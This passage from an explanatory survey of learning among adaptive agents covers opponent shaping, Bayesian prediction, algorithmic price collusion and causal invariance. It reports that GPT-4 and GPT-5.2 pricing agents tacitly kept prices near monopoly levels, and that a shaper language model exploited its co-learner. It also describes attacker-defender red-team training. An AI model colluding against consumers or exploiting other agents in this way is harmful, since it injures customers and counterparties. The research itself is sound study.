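In the February 2026 experiments by Weis and colleagues, agents act as both naive learners and shapers, on different timescales. On the fast timescale, an agent adapts to its co-player during a game using only its network's memory, since the network's weights stay fixed. On the slow timescale, training changes the weights between games.

Within a single game, the co-player is a fixed rule with a memory, like a much more complicated tit-for-tat. The learner's problem is therefore stationary, although it can't observe the co-player's memory directly. The co-player's weights change between games, so the learner's problem changes too.

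Agents play half of their games against fixed random strategies. This part of the training problem never changes, and it rewards agents for working out whom they face. Agents trained against both fixed strategies and other learners cooperated with each other, but two tests that removed the need for inference ended in mutual defection. In one, Weis and colleagues started each game by giving the agent the fixed opponent's probabilities of cooperating, or a row of zeros if the opponent was another learner. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies.

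The second test is harder to interpret for one of the two training algorithms, because the researchers also replaced its pretraining data with random play. But agents trained with the other algorithm, a standard actor-critic method with no such pretraining, also ended up defecting.

The pretrained algorithm, predictive policy improvement, learns to predict the whole record of a game, including the agent's own moves. It then simulates continuations and favours the actions that lead to higher rewards. Training starts with 200,000 recorded games and adds 20,000 in each of 30 phases. In each phase, the network retrains from scratch on all the games collected so far. The final batch is only 2.5% of the data, so the training data changes slowly, as in fictitious play.

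An agent's predictions still affect what they predict, because they determine how the agent plays and so what data it collects next. Weis and colleagues define a predictive equilibrium as a point where every agent's model is the best possible fit to the games the agents play using those models. They prove, under continuity assumptions, that a local version of this equilibrium always exists, where gradient steps would leave every model unchanged. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find it.

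The experiments are also small. They used one game with two players and two actions, a recurrent network with 128 hidden units, and ten random seeds for the main result. In a separate test, pairs of extortioners trained with the actor-critic method first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to defection.

### Beliefs that include the other learner

A Bayesian agent can predict changing co-players without assuming stationarity. It starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment, each of which can fully describe how the co-players learn. It gives every hypothesis $\nu$ a prior probability $w(\nu)$, predicts with the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions, and updates the weights as it observes more.

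The prior contains a grain of truth if it gives the actual environment a probability $w$ above zero. The agent's predictions of everything it will observe then converge to the true probabilities, and its total prediction error is at most proportional to $\log(1/w)$.

The matching-pennies opponent shows heads with probability 0.7 at first and lowers this by 0.1 after every block in which the learner showed heads. Suppose the learner gives this rule a prior probability of one in a million and otherwise believes that the opponent stays at 0.7 forever. If the learner keeps showing heads, the opponent reaches 0.3 in the fifth block, where each round multiplies the odds in favour of the correct rule by about 1.4 on average. About 41 such rounds make the two hypotheses equally likely, even without the evidence from earlier blocks. Once the learner is confident of the rule, it can predict the next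 change. But if the correct rule had a prior probability of zero, no evidence would raise it.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that play between such agents converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if every player sees all the moves, best-responds to its beliefs and has a grain of truth (recounted in Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*). The players don't need to know each other's payoffs. The result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem for uncoupled rules, because these players remember the whole history and their priors already allow for the strategies the others will use. The equilibrium may still be a bad one, such as constant defection.

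A player who optimises against its beliefs may behave in a way that a similar opponent's beliefs rule out, a difficulty that Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues trace to John Nachbar among others. Suppose each player believes that the other's moves depend only on the previous round. To learn which rule of this kind the other follows, a player counts moves over the entire game. Its own play then depends on much more than the previous round, so the opponent has given its actual strategy a probability of zero. Adding this counting strategy to the opponent's hypotheses would change the opponent's best response, which might then fall outside the first player's hypotheses. The set of hypotheses therefore has to be large enough to include the agents that reason with it.

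AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Its prior covers every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable, so a world containing a second AIXI is not among its hypotheses.

Reflective oracles solve this problem in theory. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even if the program can consult the same oracle. A program could query the oracle about whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random, so that the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. Players in the equilibrium of matching pennies also avoid endless second-guessing by randomizing.

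Earlier researchers had used reflective oracles to give AIXI-like agents a grain of truth about each other. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues extended the result to embedded Bayesian agents, which predict their own actions along with everything else. They proved that these agents' hypotheses can include every computable world and worlds containing agents like themselves. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Two identical agents can therefore cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

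The guarantee covers only what the agents observe, not what would have happened if they had acted differently. An agent that wrongly believes any change of policy would be disastrous may never test that belief. This is a serious gap for opponent shaping, where an agent needs to know how its co-players would respond to behaviour it has not yet tried.

No computer can run these agents exactly. A program can at best produce a series of guesses that approach a reflective oracle's answers, with no way to determine how close any guess is. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues also constructed an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, but it requires all the agents to share one prior and to plan only a limited number of steps ahead. They describe training neural networks to reliably approximate this kind of Bayesian prediction as an open problem.

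### How far each answer holds

Opponent awareness restores stationarity for a single shaper whose co-players follow fixed learning rules. Consistent LOLA and reflective oracles show that two equally sophisticated learners can, in principle, predict each other without an endless series of levels. But they need matching rules, or priors that already allow for each other, and ordinary training ensures neither, so for most learners that people can train today, the problem moves up a level.

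Moving the problem up a level can still be worthwhile, because stationarity doesn't guarantee good outcomes and agents can reach them without it. The tandem riders predict each other perfectly and still do worse than they would at equilibrium. The agents that Weis and colleagues trained never had a stationary training problem, but they learned to cooperate because each could still change how the other played.

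## What happens when pricing algorithms and language models adapt to each other?

Two competing shops face a version of the prisoner's dilemma. If both keep their prices high, both do well, but each can gain by undercutting the other. Cooperation in this game is bad for customers, so economists want to know whether pricing programs that adapt to each other learn to cooperate.

### Sellers that use Q-learning

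Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers of similar products. In every period, each seller picks one of 15 prices. The cheaper product sells more but doesn't take the whole market. Each unit costs 1 to supply. The competitive price, which both sellers charge in the one-period equilibrium, is about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93.

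Each seller runs its own Q-learning program. The state is both sellers' last prices, so each program's table has 225 states and 3,375 entries. The programs start by picking prices at random and gradually explore less. They are not instructed to coordinate, and they interact only through prices.

The study measures success by the profit gain,

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is a seller's average profit after learning, $\pi^N$ is its profit at competitive prices (about 0.223 per period), and $\pi^M$ is its profit at monopoly prices (about 0.337). Across a wide range of learning rates and exploration schedules, the average profit gain was between 70% and 90%. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, it was 85%, or about 0.32 per period. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

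High profits might only mean that the sellers had failed to learn that undercutting pays. To check, Calvano and colleagues stopped the learning and forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, so that the sellers could react to each other only with the strategies they had already learned. For example, if both charge 1.78 and one drops to 1.62, its profit rises from 0.323 to 0.355 in that period. The other seller then cuts its own price to about 1.54, and both usually return to 1.78 within five to seven periods. Such a cut lowered the seller's discounted profits by 3–4% on average and paid off in fewer than 5% of cases. Sellers with no memory, which cannot punish price cuts, earned only slightly more than the coarse price grid alone would explain. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the sellers had learned to collude by punishing price cuts.

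### Training time, exploration and synchronous updates

One objection is that learning takes too long to matter. At one typical setting, strategies settled after 850,000 periods on average, or about eight years if a period lasts five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise much earlier and that firms can train their algorithms in simulation. The algorithm in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), for example, learned by self-play beforehand and did not learn during the experiment. But an algorithm trained in simulation meets an unfamiliar rival in the market. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new rivals and let them keep learning, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

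Another objection is that sellers may stop trying price cuts before learning what they are worth. Each seller's experiments make the other's problem nonstationary, so strategies settle only once exploration has nearly ended. In the main setting, a seller still picks a random price 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2% of the time after a million. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports that high Q-learning prices appear late and abruptly, probably because exploration has become rare. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows in theory that Q-learning with limited experimentation can keep prices high whether or not those prices fit equilibrium incentives. Against this objection, profits in the 2020 simulations rose gradually while the sellers were still exploring, and they tended to be highest when exploration was extensive.

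The last objection is about which values the programs update. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the value of the price the seller charged, while a synchronous update revises the values of all 15 prices each period, using what each would have earned against the rival's actual price. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) recounts a finding by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes that synchronous updates drive prices down to the competitive level when sellers care only about the current period. A seller charging 1.78 would see immediately that 1.62 earns more. But this comparison, like ordinary regret, ignores how the rival would respond in the next period, so it doesn't show what far-sighted sellers would learn. A seller also needs to know a good deal about demand to calculate what other prices would have earned.

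### Is the price war really a punishment?

In October 2026, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers and tested them with learning switched off. A forced price cut again led to a short price war, but so did a forced price rise. When one seller raised its price to the monopoly level, the other cut its own in 960 of the pairs. In 914 pairs, prices ended up at the same point or in the same cycle from all 225 states, so they would have recovered from any disturbance. These results show that a drop in prices followed by a recovery is weak evidence of a punishment strategy. They don't rule one out, because a punishment strategy may respond to every departure from the agreed price.

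Stronger evidence comes from testing whether a seller could gain from a deviation more complex than a single price cut. With the partner's strategy fixed, the seller faces a decision process with 225 states, which the researchers solved exactly. A single price cut did not increase profit in 92% of pairs, but the best possible plan earned 17.5% more on average than the seller's learned strategy.

This seems to contradict the 2020 study, in which about half the sessions ended in an equilibrium and sellers gave up only 0.2% of their profit on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation covered only single price changes from the usual prices, after which the seller returned to its learned strategy. If that strategy handles price wars badly, a seller can lose money by cutting its price and then returning to it, even if better choices after the cut would make money. Lopes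 de Moraes and De Losso also used shorter training, which explains part of the gap. In five pairs trained with the original stopping rule, the best plan gained 10.4%.

So the sellers seem to keep prices high partly because they never discover profitable deviations. However, the 17.5% gain is against a partner that never learns. A partner that kept learning might respond to being exploited, so the figure is not a prediction of what a seller would gain in a live market.

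Prices were also much lower when the frozen sellers faced sellers they had not trained with. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, they averaged 0.67 with their training partners and 0.13 with sellers from other runs. Like the drones that had learned to avoid only each other, the sellers had learned a convention that only their training partners shared. Bringing new sellers into a market could therefore lower prices, but the 2020 rematches suggest that programs that keep learning would raise them again.

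### German petrol stations

The main field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that adopting the software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it. This pattern is hard to explain by better demand prediction alone, which should also help stations with no competitors.

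Another article called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, by two of the same researchers (Clark and Ershov, 2023), estimates the average increase at about 15%, and at almost 40% in small markets where all stations adopted. After that, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The simulated Q-learning sellers, by contrast, started price wars after price rises as well as cuts.

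Nobody outside the companies knew which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in four kinds of behaviour, such as how often a station changed its price. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these behaviours changed within four weeks, and about 20% of stations did. Stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect margins, so the study used adoption by other stations of the same brand to predict each station's decision. The estimate is sound only if a brand's decision affects a station's margins through the software alone.

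The software's vendors say it learns continuously from new sales and prices. The study had no direct evidence of this learning, so the stations' programs may have been learning from each other or following fixed rules that respond quickly. It was also unclear whether competing stations had bought the same program. If they had, a common supplier could explain some of the coordination.

### Language models as sellers

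Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of periods of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in nearly the same market as the Q-learning sellers for 300 periods. In each period, each model received the last 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, plus notes it had written to itself. The researchers told it to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or the kind of rival it faced. The models' weights stayed fixed, so they adapted only within a run, through the price history and their notes.

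The researchers ran 21 markets with each of two prompts. Both prompts produced prices above the competitive level. The first prompt mentioned that pricing below the competitor typically increases sales, and the second just repeated the importance of profit. The second prompt led to substantially higher prices, with profits close to a monopolist's.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound runs to an early period and replaced one model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then set substantially higher prices, which is evidence that the content of the notes affects the model's behavior. In the August 2026 version of the study, the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

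*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a harsher market, where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Most standard learning algorithms end up near the competitive price in this market. After 10 million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB, an algorithm that favours options it is still uncertain about, were near that price. PPO usually priced competitively even though it plans for future rewards, so planning ahead is not enough to produce high prices. Regret theory allows both competitive and high prices. Bichler and colleagues cite a proof that in this market every correlated equilibrium limits a seller's profit to the margin from a single price step, whereas some coarse correlated equilibria have high prices.

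With language models, the result depended on the setup. Models that chose a price every period and saw the full history, including the rival's prices, kept prices high when they played each other, and consumers kept only 15% of the total surplus. Consumers kept 95% when the models saw only summaries of their own results and issued a set of price probabilities every 25 or 50 periods. Further tests, in a market like the one in the 2020 study, showed that the difference came mainly from the information the models received. Hiding the rival's price or summarising the history each roughly halved the price elevation, while switching from single prices to probabilities made no real difference.

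Hiding the rival's price does not always help consumers, though. In one run, a model that was not shown its rival's price learned from its own sales that high prices worked, because the rival kept returning to a high price. The cheapest offer averaged 0.26 over the last 100 periods, well above the top of the competitive range, about 0.13. Many of these mixed markets were run only once, so the results show what can happen but not how often.

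The study also tested language models against algorithms that were still learning. Over 2,000 periods, the language model given summarised information earned 71–72% of total profits against each of four standard learners, mainly by undercutting them. These learners can take hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, so the model profited from their slowness. The language model that saw the full history did worse against a faster algorithm, which used the visible prices to work out what every alternative price would have earned. That algorithm kept its price just below the language model's and took 71% of the profits over 300 periods.

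In another run, the rival was a simple rule that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step otherwise. A tie counted as a sale. From the third period on, the language model matched the rule's price, and both prices rose to the maximum allowed by period 21. The rule never changed, but the model's behaviour determined the prices it set.

### Opponent shaping between language models

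Language models can also adapt through changes to their weights. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one model can steer another's training, using two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model. In each round, each model chose an action by producing a single token. The naive learner updated its weights with PPO after every 20-round episode. The shaper, whose prompt also contained a running count of past outcomes, updated only after five episodes, so its training rewarded it for influencing the naive learner's updates.

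The games included Stag Hunt, where two hunters do best if both go for a stag, but a hunter can catch a hare alone for a smaller, safer reward. The average scores per round were:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| **Matching pennies** | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| **Chicken** | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
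| **Stag Hunt** | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

Both models learned during training, but the scores come from 100 games played afterwards. Results were similar when the naive learner started out cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Giving an agent a summary of past play without training it as a shaper did not produce the effect.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper exploited its co-player more than earlier shapers, which learned extortion. An extortioner leaves its co-player slightly better off than under mutual defection, but this naive learner earned 0.10 when it could have guaranteed itself 1 by always defecting. In matching pennies, it could have held the shaper to 0 by mixing its actions evenly. Perhaps the naive learner did so poorly because it had almost stopped trying other actions, like the Q-learning sellers that never discovered profitable price cuts. The shaper lowered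 its cooperation in stages, holding it steady for a while between reductions.

Shaping helped both players in Stag Hunt, where 90% of the runs with two naive learners had settled on hunting hares. It also produced mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma where the researchers changed the shaper's rewards to favour that outcome. These experiments used one small model, two actions per game and no conversation, so it is unclear how far larger models that negotiate in words could shape each other.

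### Training an attacker and a defender together

In self-play training, a language model plays both sides of a game, and reinforcement learning updates its weights according to who wins. The opponent improves along with the model, so the games stay difficult without anyone writing harder ones.

Safety training can apply the same idea to models with opposing goals. An attacker model writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, a defender model responds, and a judge scores the response. The attacker earns a reward when the answer is unsafe, and the defender earns one when it is safe and still useful. Both models' weights change during training, so each faces endogenous nonstationarity by design.

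With a fixed set of attacks, the defender's problem is stationary, but the defender soon has little left to learn from the set. If it already handles 990 of 1,000 prompts, only ten still reveal a weakness, and it may learn to recognise those ten without becoming safer in general. An attacker that keeps learning can look for new weaknesses, but it can also get stuck on one kind of attack. The two models can also cycle, with the defender losing its resistance to old attacks as it learns to resist new ones.

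The attacker's success rate during training is therefore a poor measure of safety. If it falls from 40% to 10%, the defender may have improved, or the attacker may have stopped finding new attacks. A fairer test is to freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it, then do the same with a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks using equal compute. The attacker has to be new because, as in the Go experiments, a defender can beat every adversary it trained against and still be vulnerable to another. The test also has to include harmless requests, since a defender that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly safe.

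## What does causal invariance promise, and where do adaptive agents break it?

A policy that passes every available test may still fail under untested conditions. Research on causality offers a more general guarantee by identifying mechanisms that stay the same when other parts of the world change, so that predictions based on them remain valid in new environments. This works for many natural changes, but other agents can undermine it by changing their behaviour in response to the policy.

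### Independent mechanisms and invariant prediction

A causal model describes how each variable arises from its direct causes. If $\text{pa}_i$ stands for the direct causes of $x_i$, the joint distribution is

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i P(x_i|\text{pa}_i)$$

Each factor is a mechanism. Under the assumption of independent causal mechanisms, the factors neither influence nor carry information about each other, so an intervention can replace one without changing the others. This is appealing because, as *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) explains, an agent with the right causal model could adapt to a shift by updating only the few mechanisms that the shift affected.

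Suppose rainfall $X$ determines a river's level $Y=X+\varepsilon$, and a gauge shows $Z=Y+\eta$. All quantities are measured relative to their averages, and $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are independent noise with variance 1. In a region where rainfall has variance 1, the best linear prediction of the level from the gauge is $\tfrac23Z$. In a stormier region where rainfall has variance 8, it is $0.9Z$. The best prediction from rainfall is $X$ in both regions, and it stays valid if someone replaces the gauge. It fails if someone dams the river, because the dam changes how rainfall produces the level.

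Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, state the general conditions. Let $S$ be the set of all direct causes of a target $Y$. In each environment $e$,

$$Y^e=g(X_S^e,\varepsilon^e)$$

where $g$ and the distribution of the noise are the same in every environment, and the noise is independent of the direct causes. The environments may differ by any interventions on the other variables, but not on $Y$ itself. Prediction from $X_S$ then stays valid in all of them. Using indirect causes, or leaving out a direct one, can break the guarantee.

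The independence condition also rules out feedback through the target. If an operator releases water upstream whenever the river is low, the inflow depends on the level and therefore on the noise. Peters and colleagues left open how far their approach extends to general feedback.

They also use invariance to discover causes. Their method tests which sets of variables predict the target in the same way across environments, and keeps only the variables that appear in every set that passes. If the environments are identical, wrong sets can pass too, so how much we can learn from the test depends on how the environments differ.

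### The invariant part of a Markov game

One step of a Markov game with $N$ agents factors in the same way:

$$P(s,a_1,\dots,a_N,s')=P(s)\;\prod_{j=1}^{N}\pi_j(a_j|s)\;P(s'|s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$$

When a co-player learns, it replaces its own factor $\pi_j$ but leaves the last factor unchanged, which is why MADDPG's centralised critics take all agents' actions as input.

But the learner has to act before it knows what its co-players will do, so the transition law of its induced decision process averages that last factor over their current policies. The state and the learner's own action are only some of the direct causes, so this law is not guaranteed to be invariant. It can change whenever the co-players change their policies, including when they do so in response to the learner.

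Suppose a self-driving car and a human driver reach a junction together. Waiting earns the car 0. Going earns +1 if the other driver yields and −4 if not, because the car then has to make an emergency stop. If the other driver yields with probability $y$, going is worth

$$y-4(1-y)=5y-4$$

At a yielding rate of 0.9, going is worth +0.5, so the car goes. Over time, other drivers notice that the car always stops if they keep moving, and some no longer yield. Once the rate falls to 0.7, going is worth −0.5. The physics hasn't changed, so each combination of actions still has the same result. But knowing those results is not enough to choose an action, because the choice also depends on whether other drivers yield more than 80% of the time.

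Now suppose the developers collected their data before releasing the car, in three towns where drivers yield to each other at rates of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. The average reward for going would be +0.25, +0.50 and +0.75. Going is the best action in every town, so even developers who judged the policy by its worst town would have certified "go", and more data from these towns would only have made them more confident. A strict invariance test could at least have detected that the average reward differs between towns. But if all three rates had been 0.9, the average reward would have passed the test even though it is not a mechanism.

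No town had a rate of 0.7 when the developers collected their data, because the car had not yet caused the drop. They could have allowed for such a town anyway, but a worst-case rule would have made the car always wait, losing 0.5 per crossing wherever drivers still yield 90% of the time.

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) use "train-test-deploy gap" to mean the difference between performance on historical data and performance after others have responded. At the junction, this gap is the drop from +0.5 to −0.5. They argue that the more aggressively a policy exploits a historical pattern, the faster others adapt and make the pattern obsolete. This holds at the junction but not in every game. In Chicken, naive learners give way to a player that keeps driving straight, so exploiting their caution reinforces it.

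### Drawing the links between policies

An ordinary causal graph can show that one driver sees what the other does, but not that one driver's policy depends on the other's. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) add dependencies between policies to the graph and call the result a mechanised game. Every variable gets an extra parent node that represents its mechanism. For a decision, the mechanism is the agent's decision rule, and for any other variable it is the parameters of its distribution. Arrows into a decision rule show which other mechanisms matter when the agent chooses that rule.

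At the junction, each driver's rule has one arrow from that driver's payoffs and another from the other driver's rule. No arrows lead into the payoffs or the physics, so neither depends on anyone's policy. The two rules form a loop, and several pairs of rules may be consistent with it. If every agent makes one decision and chooses a best response, the consistent combinations are the Nash equilibria.

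Hammond and colleagues conclude that games break the assumption of independent causal mechanisms. Richens and Everitt (2024) likewise note in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that this assumption is equivalent to assuming that no agents helped generate the data.

Mechanised games also distinguish interventions by when they happen. A pre-policy intervention comes before the agents choose their rules, so they can take it into account, while a post-policy intervention comes afterwards, when they can no longer adjust. If the developers secretly switch the car from waiting to going, the intervention is post-policy, so other drivers still yield at a rate of 0.9 and each crossing earns +0.5. If the switch is pre-policy and the drivers know about it and adapt, each crossing earns −0.5.

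*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the framework to interventions that only some agents can see. Suppose half the other drivers are commuters who know the car and yield at a rate of 0.7, and half are visitors who yield at a rate of 0.9. The average rate is then 0.8, and going is worth exactly 0.

Both papers also use a job market example. A worker, equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, may go to university before applying to a firm. The firm sees only whether the worker went to university. Getting the job raises the worker's payoff by 5, while going to university lowers it by 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

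In one kind of equilibrium, nobody goes to university and the firm hires everyone. The firm never meets a graduate, so its probability $q$ of hiring one could be anything. If a post-policy intervention sends the worker to university, the worker gets $5q-1.5$ on average, which could be anywhere from −1.5 to 3.5. If the firm instead knows in advance that every worker will go, it expects +0.5 from hiring and −0.5 from rejecting, so it hires and the worker gets 3.5. Data from the original equilibrium cannot reveal $q$, because no worker there goes to university.

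### The Lucas critique

Economists identified this problem long before machine learning researchers did. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that statistical relationships estimated under one government policy may not hold under another, because people's decisions depend on the policy they expect. For example, unexpected inflation may raise employment for a while. But if a central bank keeps inflation high to keep employment high, people come to expect the inflation and the effect fades.

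One recent reply is that some policy changes are too small to alter what people expect. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (Wang, 2026) studies what would happen if a central bank set a different path for interest rates over a limited period. In one design, each departure from the bank's usual rule comes as a surprise. Wang considers this design most credible for short periods and moderate departures. If departures are large, persistent and in the same direction, people may infer that the rule itself has changed and revise their beliefs.

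Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, ran into this limit when calculating a US interest-rate path from the start of 2006. The path required large surprises in several consecutive periods, which they say makes it less credible that people would be surprised each time.

A small trial at the junction would have the same limitation. Suppose the yielding rate falls in proportion to how often drivers meet a car that always goes. A trial that covers 1% of crossings lowers the rate from 0.9 to 0.898, and going earns +0.49. That figure is accurate for the trial, but a fleet that covered every crossing would earn −0.5.

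In another design, the bank announces the path in advance, so the estimates include people's reaction to it. Kitagawa and Martinalli cite work by McKay and Wolf and by Barnichon and Mesters showing that such estimates can withstand the Lucas critique in a large class of linear models, if researchers can identify the effects of several distinct policy shocks. For this kind of analysis, Wang requires that policy affect private behaviour only through the expected path of the policy instrument. People's response to a given path is then invariant, even though their behaviour changes with the path. The equivalent for the car would be to learn how the yielding rate depends on its policy, which requires data from several policies that other drivers have had time to notice.

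### Policies that ignore unstable clues

*Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) applies invariance to decisions. In each round, an agent observes some features of its situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, which may also depend on hidden features. Environments may differ in how the features arise, but the rule that turns features and actions into rewards stays the same. The environment is set before each round, and the agent's policy does not affect it.

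Here is a version of their example with simple numbers. A doctor chooses between two treatments, one worth $X_2+U$ to the patient and the other worth $-(X_2+U)$. The doctor can see the test result $X_2$ but not the genetic factor $U$. A blood marker $X_1$ equals $U$ plus noise on one continent and $-U$ plus noise on another. If $X_2$, $U$ and the noise are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the average rewards are:

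| Policy | First continent | Second continent |
|---|---|---|
| **Best policy on the first continent, using the marker and the test** | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| **Best policy using only the test** | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The marker is helpful on the first continent but misleading on the second. The test result by itself is an invariant set of features, because a policy that uses only the test result has the same average reward on both continents for any given result. An invariant policy is one that uses only the features in such a set.

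Saengkyongam and colleagues proved that if an invariant set exists, the invariant policy that does best in the observed environments has a weak guarantee. In every environment, its average reward is at least as high as that of any policy that always takes the same action. Under two further conditions, it also has the highest worst-case average reward of any policy. First, every hidden feature must affect the reward directly. Second, for every environment, there must be another in which the observed features have the same distribution but the unstable ones, like the blood marker, carry no information about the hidden ones.

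To find the invariant features from data, the agent also needs training environments varied enough that any feature invariant across them is invariant in all other environments. If the agent observes everything relevant, it can simply pool the data from all the training environments.

The theorem does not apply to the junction as described, even if drivers never react to the car. Whether the other driver is about to yield is a hidden feature that affects the reward, and its probability differs between towns. An invariant set would exist only if the car could observe something that accounted for the whole difference, such as a headlight flash that meant the same in every town. If drivers do react to the car, the environment also depends on the policy, which the set-up excludes.

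### What a robust agent must have learned

In the opposite direction, Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that copes with enough different shifts must have learned a causal model. If the agent's decisions are optimal under all the shifts covered by the proof, an observer who knows its objective can reconstruct the causal model from those decisions. This holds for almost all environments in which no single policy is optimal under every shift.

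The shifts are local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores all other variables. For example, it might move an object by one metre or force a traffic light to stay red. The agent has to handle such interventions on every variable, but it is told which shift has taken place.

The junction example shows how the reconstruction works. Suppose an experimenter lets the other driver act normally with probability $q$ and otherwise prevents them from yielding. The yielding rate is then $0.9q$, so an optimal agent that knows $q$ switches from going to waiting when $q$ falls below $0.8/0.9\approx0.889$. An observer who knows the payoffs but not the normal yielding rate can recover that rate from the switching point by calculating $0.8/0.889\approx0.9$. Repeating the experiment with the weather fixed first as wet and then as dry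 would show whether rain affects yielding.

If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstructed probabilities contain an error that grows in proportion to the agent's regret while the regret is small. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can find a nearly optimal policy for any known shift of this kind. *General agents contain world models* (2025) finds that pursuing many goals in one environment requires less causal knowledge than coping with many environments, because the agent need not know how variables affect each other within the same time step.

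Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not influence the parts of the environment that affect its reward. Estimating a patient's risk meets this condition, but driving a car whose policy changes how often other drivers yield does not. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, removed the restriction and applied the result to settings with several agents. However, the algorithm in their workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, requires the probabilities of the decision's immediate effects as input. If the other drivers' reaction is one of those effects, its probabilities must be known in advance, even though the car needs to learn them.

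Both results assume an agent that is already robust and do not show how to train one. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. The data from the three towns include no cars that always go, so an agent cannot learn from them how drivers would respond to such a car.

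## Which invariance guarantees survive when others respond?

Suppose developers retrain the self-driving car after every release, using only the latest data. While the car always waits, 90% of other drivers yield, so the data favour going. Once the car always goes, only 70% yield, and the data favour waiting. If drivers start yielding more often again when the car goes back to waiting, each release reverses the one before. Some invariance guarantees still hold under this feedback, depending on how the other drivers' response enters the data.

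### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, set out a general framework for models that change the data they are meant to predict. If deploying a model with parameters $\theta$ produces data with distribution $D(\theta)$, its performative risk is its average loss $\ell$ on that data:

$$\text{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

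A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces:

$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Retraining a stable model therefore returns the same model. At the junction, let $\theta$ be the probability that the car goes, and suppose other drivers yield at a rate of $0.9-0.2\theta$. Going is then worth $0.5-\theta$ per crossing. The only stable policy is $\theta=0.5$, where going and waiting are worth the same. Retraining from any other policy doesn't reach $\theta=0.5$, because the best fit to the data collected under that policy is either to always go or to never go.

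Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data distribution moves per unit change in the parameters. The earth mover's distance measures this movement as the least average distance that probability must be shifted to turn one distribution into the other. The constant $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the data or the parameters, and $\gamma$ is the loss's minimum curvature in the parameters. With more curvature, the best fit moves less when the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$.

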